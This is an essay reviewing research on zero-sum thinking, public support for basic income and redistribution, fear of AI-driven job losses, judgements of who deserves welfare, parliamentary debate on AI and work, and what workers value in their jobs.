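In the 1960s the anthropologist George Foster argued that villagers in rural Mexico held an "image of limited good", in which anyone who got ahead must have taken something from the rest. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, looked for the same belief in the modern United States. Between 2020 and 2023 they asked about 20,400 US residents how far they agreed with four statements:

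- When one ethnic group gets richer, other groups generally pay for it.
- When non-citizens do better, citizens generally pay for it.
- When one country makes more money from trade, the other makes less.
- When one income class gets wealthier, other classes usually pay for it.

"Agree" was the most common answer only for the statement about income classes. But people who agreed with one statement were more likely to agree with the others, so Chinoy and colleagues combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.51.

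Scores vary with family history. The survey asked people to rate their own household's income, and that of their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents, against other households' on a five-point scale. Scores are about 0.02 lower for each point a family rose from one generation to the next, while falling makes little difference. Immigrants score about 0.04 lower than people whose families have been in the country for generations, and immigrants' children about 0.03 lower. Black Americans score about 0.05 higher than White Americans. Among Black respondents, those who reported an enslaved ancestor score another 0.02 higher, although 44 per cent did not know whether they had one.

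Chinoy and colleagues think people learn from experience whether one person's success has to hurt another, and pass the lesson on to their children. Immigrants who prosper without making their neighbours poorer learn that it doesn't have to, while families whose labour others took by force learn that it does. The differences between groups are small, however, and even the gap in zero-sum beliefs between Black and White Americans is only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

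Economic growth during childhood may also matter. Younger Americans are more zero-sum than older ones, and they grew up when the incomes of the poorer half of the population were rising more slowly. Age alone could explain this, so Chinoy and colleagues turned to the World Values Survey, which asks respondents in many countries whether people can get rich only at others' expense or wealth can grow enough for everyone. Because countries boomed and stagnated at different times, the researchers could separate the effect of growth from that of age. People whose country grew faster in their first 20 years were less zero-sum.

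This effect is small too. Growing up with annual growth five percentage points faster lowers the score by about 0.02. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, output growth reaches 18 per cent a year instead of 2, which would lower the score by about 0.06 if the relationship held that far outside the data. The relationship might not hold if the growth went mainly to the owners of machines. Rising through their own work also seems to make families less zero-sum, and people on a basic income would lose that chance.

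### Redistribution and outsiders

The estimates imply that, among Americans with household incomes above $100,000, those who agree with all four statements score about 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of support for redistribution than those who disagree with all four. Among Americans with household incomes below $25,000, the gap is only about 0.065. The belief therefore makes the most difference among people who would probably pay for redistribution, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that some owners of machines would support a basic income.

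But someone who agrees with all four statements is also likely to score nearly 0.09 higher on a scale of opposition to immigration. The same pattern appears within the political parties, where the most zero-sum Republicans favour redistribution more than other Republicans do, and the most zero-sum Democrats are more hostile to immigration than other Democrats.

Some of this is close to circular, since saying that the rich prosper at others' expense is already part of an argument for taxing them. When Chinoy and colleagues leave out the statement closest to each policy, the gaps shrink to about 0.06 for redistribution among high earners and 0.03 for immigration. They also cannot rule out that people who already want redistribution adopt the belief to justify it.

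Voters who see the economy as zero-sum may want a basic income to be larger but to go to fewer people. A majority could easily support a generous payment for citizens and nothing for migrants. Iran, for example, excluded Afghan refugees from its payments.

Voters who believe that immigrants gain at their expense are often wrong today, because immigrants usually work and pay taxes. These voters would be right if machines did all the work and basic income recipients shared a fixed fund, because each newcomer would reduce everyone else's payment. Surveys about today's economy may therefore understate how strongly recipients would oppose newcomers.

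Machines seem to provoke less hostility than foreigners. In a Spanish experiment, people were more willing to have the government stop a firm from replacing its staff with foreign workers than with robots. Politicians who want to exploit anger about lost jobs may therefore find it easier to blame migrants than machines, even when automation caused the losses.

### Fear of automation

More than two thirds of British workers are concerned about the economic effects of job losses from AI, according to a King's College London survey described in *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026). In a March 2026 poll of 6,594 Americans by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57 per cent said AI was moving too fast and 2 per cent said too slowly, but slightly more respondents were optimistic about its future than pessimistic.

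Many people also doubt that they will share in the gains from AI. Ipsos surveyed 1,533 American workers in June 2026 for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports that 51 per cent expect the benefits to go only or mostly to business owners and executives, while 6 per cent expect workers to gain most. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that more Americans distrust than trust the message that AI's productivity will benefit everyone, by a margin of 20 points.

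A basic income is fairly popular as a remedy, but jobs are more popular. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked American voters in July 2026 about taxing AI companies to pay for various programmes. Support was 74 per cent for job training and for creating jobs, 70 per cent for unemployment insurance and 59 per cent for UBI. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* also finds that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a UBI. Asked who should own robots and AI systems, his respondents most often said that every citizen should own an equal share, which is closer to universal basic capital than to a monthly payment.

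Polls cannot show whether fear of automation causes people to support payments or limits on technology. Three experiments provide better evidence, and they suggest that fear increases support for limits on technology more than support for payments.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and told a control group nothing. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about technological unemployment but did not change their support for a UBI, limits on automation or retraining.

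UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the 2060 forecast clearly raised people's worry about losing jobs, perhaps because it seemed more believable than the forecasts for earlier dates. The experiment took place in March 2024, so a forecast of job losses within a few years could well have a stronger effect now.

The second experiment showed workers videos of AI doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos raised support for automation taxes and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* and report the third experiment, which they ran in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Their 11,418 respondents read an imaginary politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and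 AI, or no statement.

Among respondents given no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements raised support for redistribution by similar, small amounts. Redistribution here included a universal income, minimum wages, unemployment benefits and lower taxes on labour. Fear is probably not the reason for the increase, because the optimistic statement raised support about as much as the pessimistic one. Support for taxing robots, by contrast, was clearly higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

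A 2024 OECD survey of its member countries found a somewhat different pattern. People who feared losing a job to AI were more likely to support robot taxes and a UBI, and less likely to support retraining. Fear was more strongly associated with support for robot taxes and a UBI than with support for unemployment benefits. People with this fear may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, so the experiments are better evidence of the effect of fear. But the experiments used a few paragraphs or a video, which can hardly reproduce years of worrying about a job.

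### Whom people think the state should help

Support for a payment also depends on what people think of those who receive it. *Welfare state deservingness in the era of mass higher education* (Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the five criteria that researchers usually distinguish. People are more willing to help someone who is not responsible for their situation, is grateful and cooperative, has contributed to society or will do so, belongs to their own group, and is in great need. Europeans tend to see the elderly as most deserving, followed by sick and disabled people, the unemployed and finally immigrants.

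Diessner and colleagues showed 3,916 Americans pairs of workers who had recently lost their jobs and asked which should get more income support. All the workers had held full-time jobs with the same income. Respondents were 10 percentage points less likely to choose a worker if that worker had a university education. The effect was larger among people who thought graduates would find new jobs more easily, and it grew when the researchers told people that graduates had gained more from computers and the internet.

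This could be a problem early on, because AI threatens many graduates' jobs and the public may assume that unemployed programmers will be fine. It should matter less under full automation, when a degree would not help anyone find work.

The Spanish researchers tested whether people sympathise more with workers who lose their jobs to technology. They asked respondents which of two unemployed workers should receive a basic income. Respondents were no more or less likely to choose workers who had lost their jobs to technology than those whose firms had moved abroad or had bad managers.

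By these criteria, people on a basic income would do well on need and responsibility, since nobody could blame them for failing to find jobs that did not exist. They would do worse on contribution, especially if they had never worked. Pensioners have often worked for decades, which may partly explain why Europeans rank them first. Immigrants would do worst, because they would lack a record of contributions and many voters would not see them as part of their group.

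These judgements would matter less if all voters received the same payment, because they would also be judging themselves. The judgements would matter much more if the owners of machines decided how much to pay, or if citizens voted on whether to extend the payment to somebody else.

### What parliaments talk about

Politicians seldom discuss AI and work in terms of payments. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. An AI model identified 5,317 that concerned AI and work and classified the responses they proposed. (Its judgement of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's in about 98 per cent of 538 test speeches.)

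| Response to AI's effects on work | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Investing in AI and encouraging its use | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, including income support, shorter working hours and basic income | 2.3% |

The parties disagree mainly about whether AI is good for workers. Radical-left parties call it a threat in about nine in ten of their speeches that take a clear view. Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties mention opportunities in at least 80 per cent of such speeches. So does the radical right, although workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Even speakers who describe a threat usually call for regulation. The radical left talks about compensation a little more than other parties do, but it talks much more about restricting AI than about compensation.

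Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people have so far lost their jobs to AI to form a group that demands compensation. Politicians may also have little to gain from raising the subject. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, reading an optimistic or balanced statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign a petition.

Few members of parliament have so far sided with the writers who want to guarantee an income before workers lose their bargaining power. But what members say in speeches may differ from the laws they pass, and visible job losses could change the debate quickly.

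### Whether income would be enough

A secure payment might not satisfy people who miss their work. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where he works, supported the survey. He sorted workers by what they mainly valued in their jobs and asked what they would do if they could no longer do those jobs but still had an income.

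| Main reason for valuing the job | Share of workers | What they would do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or contributing to society | About a third | 57% would volunteer or care for others |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 79% would choose leisure or travel |
| Community | 23% | 51% would volunteer or care for others, and 46% would do something like work |
| Status | 17% | 55% would start a business or look for another job |

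These motives were spread fairly evenly across income levels and between white-collar and blue-collar workers, so wanting more than money from work is not limited to people with interesting jobs. Most workers would still leave their jobs if they were guaranteed an income equal to their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if they were guaranteed 120 per cent of it.

The median worker who mainly values pay would want 70 per cent of their salary to quit. A basic income would probably pay much less. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, 70 per cent is $42,000, or three and a half times a UBI of $1,000 a month. Many people who say they would happily stop working may therefore be imagining a much more comfortable life than subsistence.

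Jacobs also found that people who worked mainly for pay were the most in favour of redistribution. But among those who expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry, people who valued purpose, community or status showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system is "rigged". A payment might do little to calm this anger, since it would not replace what they had lost.

The answers give mixed support to Duvenaud's prediction that many recipients would become something like full-time activists. People who would choose leisure are unlikely to campaign. Those who want to be useful or admired might turn to politics if it were one of the few activities left that mattered to others, but they might equally choose something non-political, such as running a choir.

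### Answers from people who still have jobs

Nearly all this evidence comes from people living in an economy that runs on human work. When Jacobs asks them to imagine giving up their jobs, their friends still have theirs. A person who stops working while others continue may lose status and company. If everyone stopped together, nobody would fall behind the others, and everyone would have plenty of company. The loss of purpose might be harder to avoid.

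Opinions about UBI could change for similar reasons. A voter who prefers a jobs guarantee today, when both policies are possible, might prefer the cash if machines did every job better and more cheaply, because the government could then offer only work that nobody needed. Someone who opposes paying people who do not work might also change their mind if they could no longer find work themselves.

Survey answers also differ from behaviour. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43 per cent of respondents said they intended to sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3 per cent signed one. Signing took little effort, but the respondents also had little at stake. People whose next meal depended on a political decision might do far more than they now expect.

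Past crises are also an imperfect guide. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the politics would be hard to forecast because the economy would be growing quickly while jobs disappeared, unlike in a normal recession. In a recession, unemployed people can hope that work will return, and governments can say they have no money. If output were soaring, neither would be plausible, and people might be angrier about a small payment or find it easier to win a larger one.

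Menon and Zhang surveyed each person only once, so their results cannot show whether people who permanently lose their work become more generous towards others in the same position or start to see them as rivals. Researchers could learn more about this by following the same people before and after they lose their jobs to AI.
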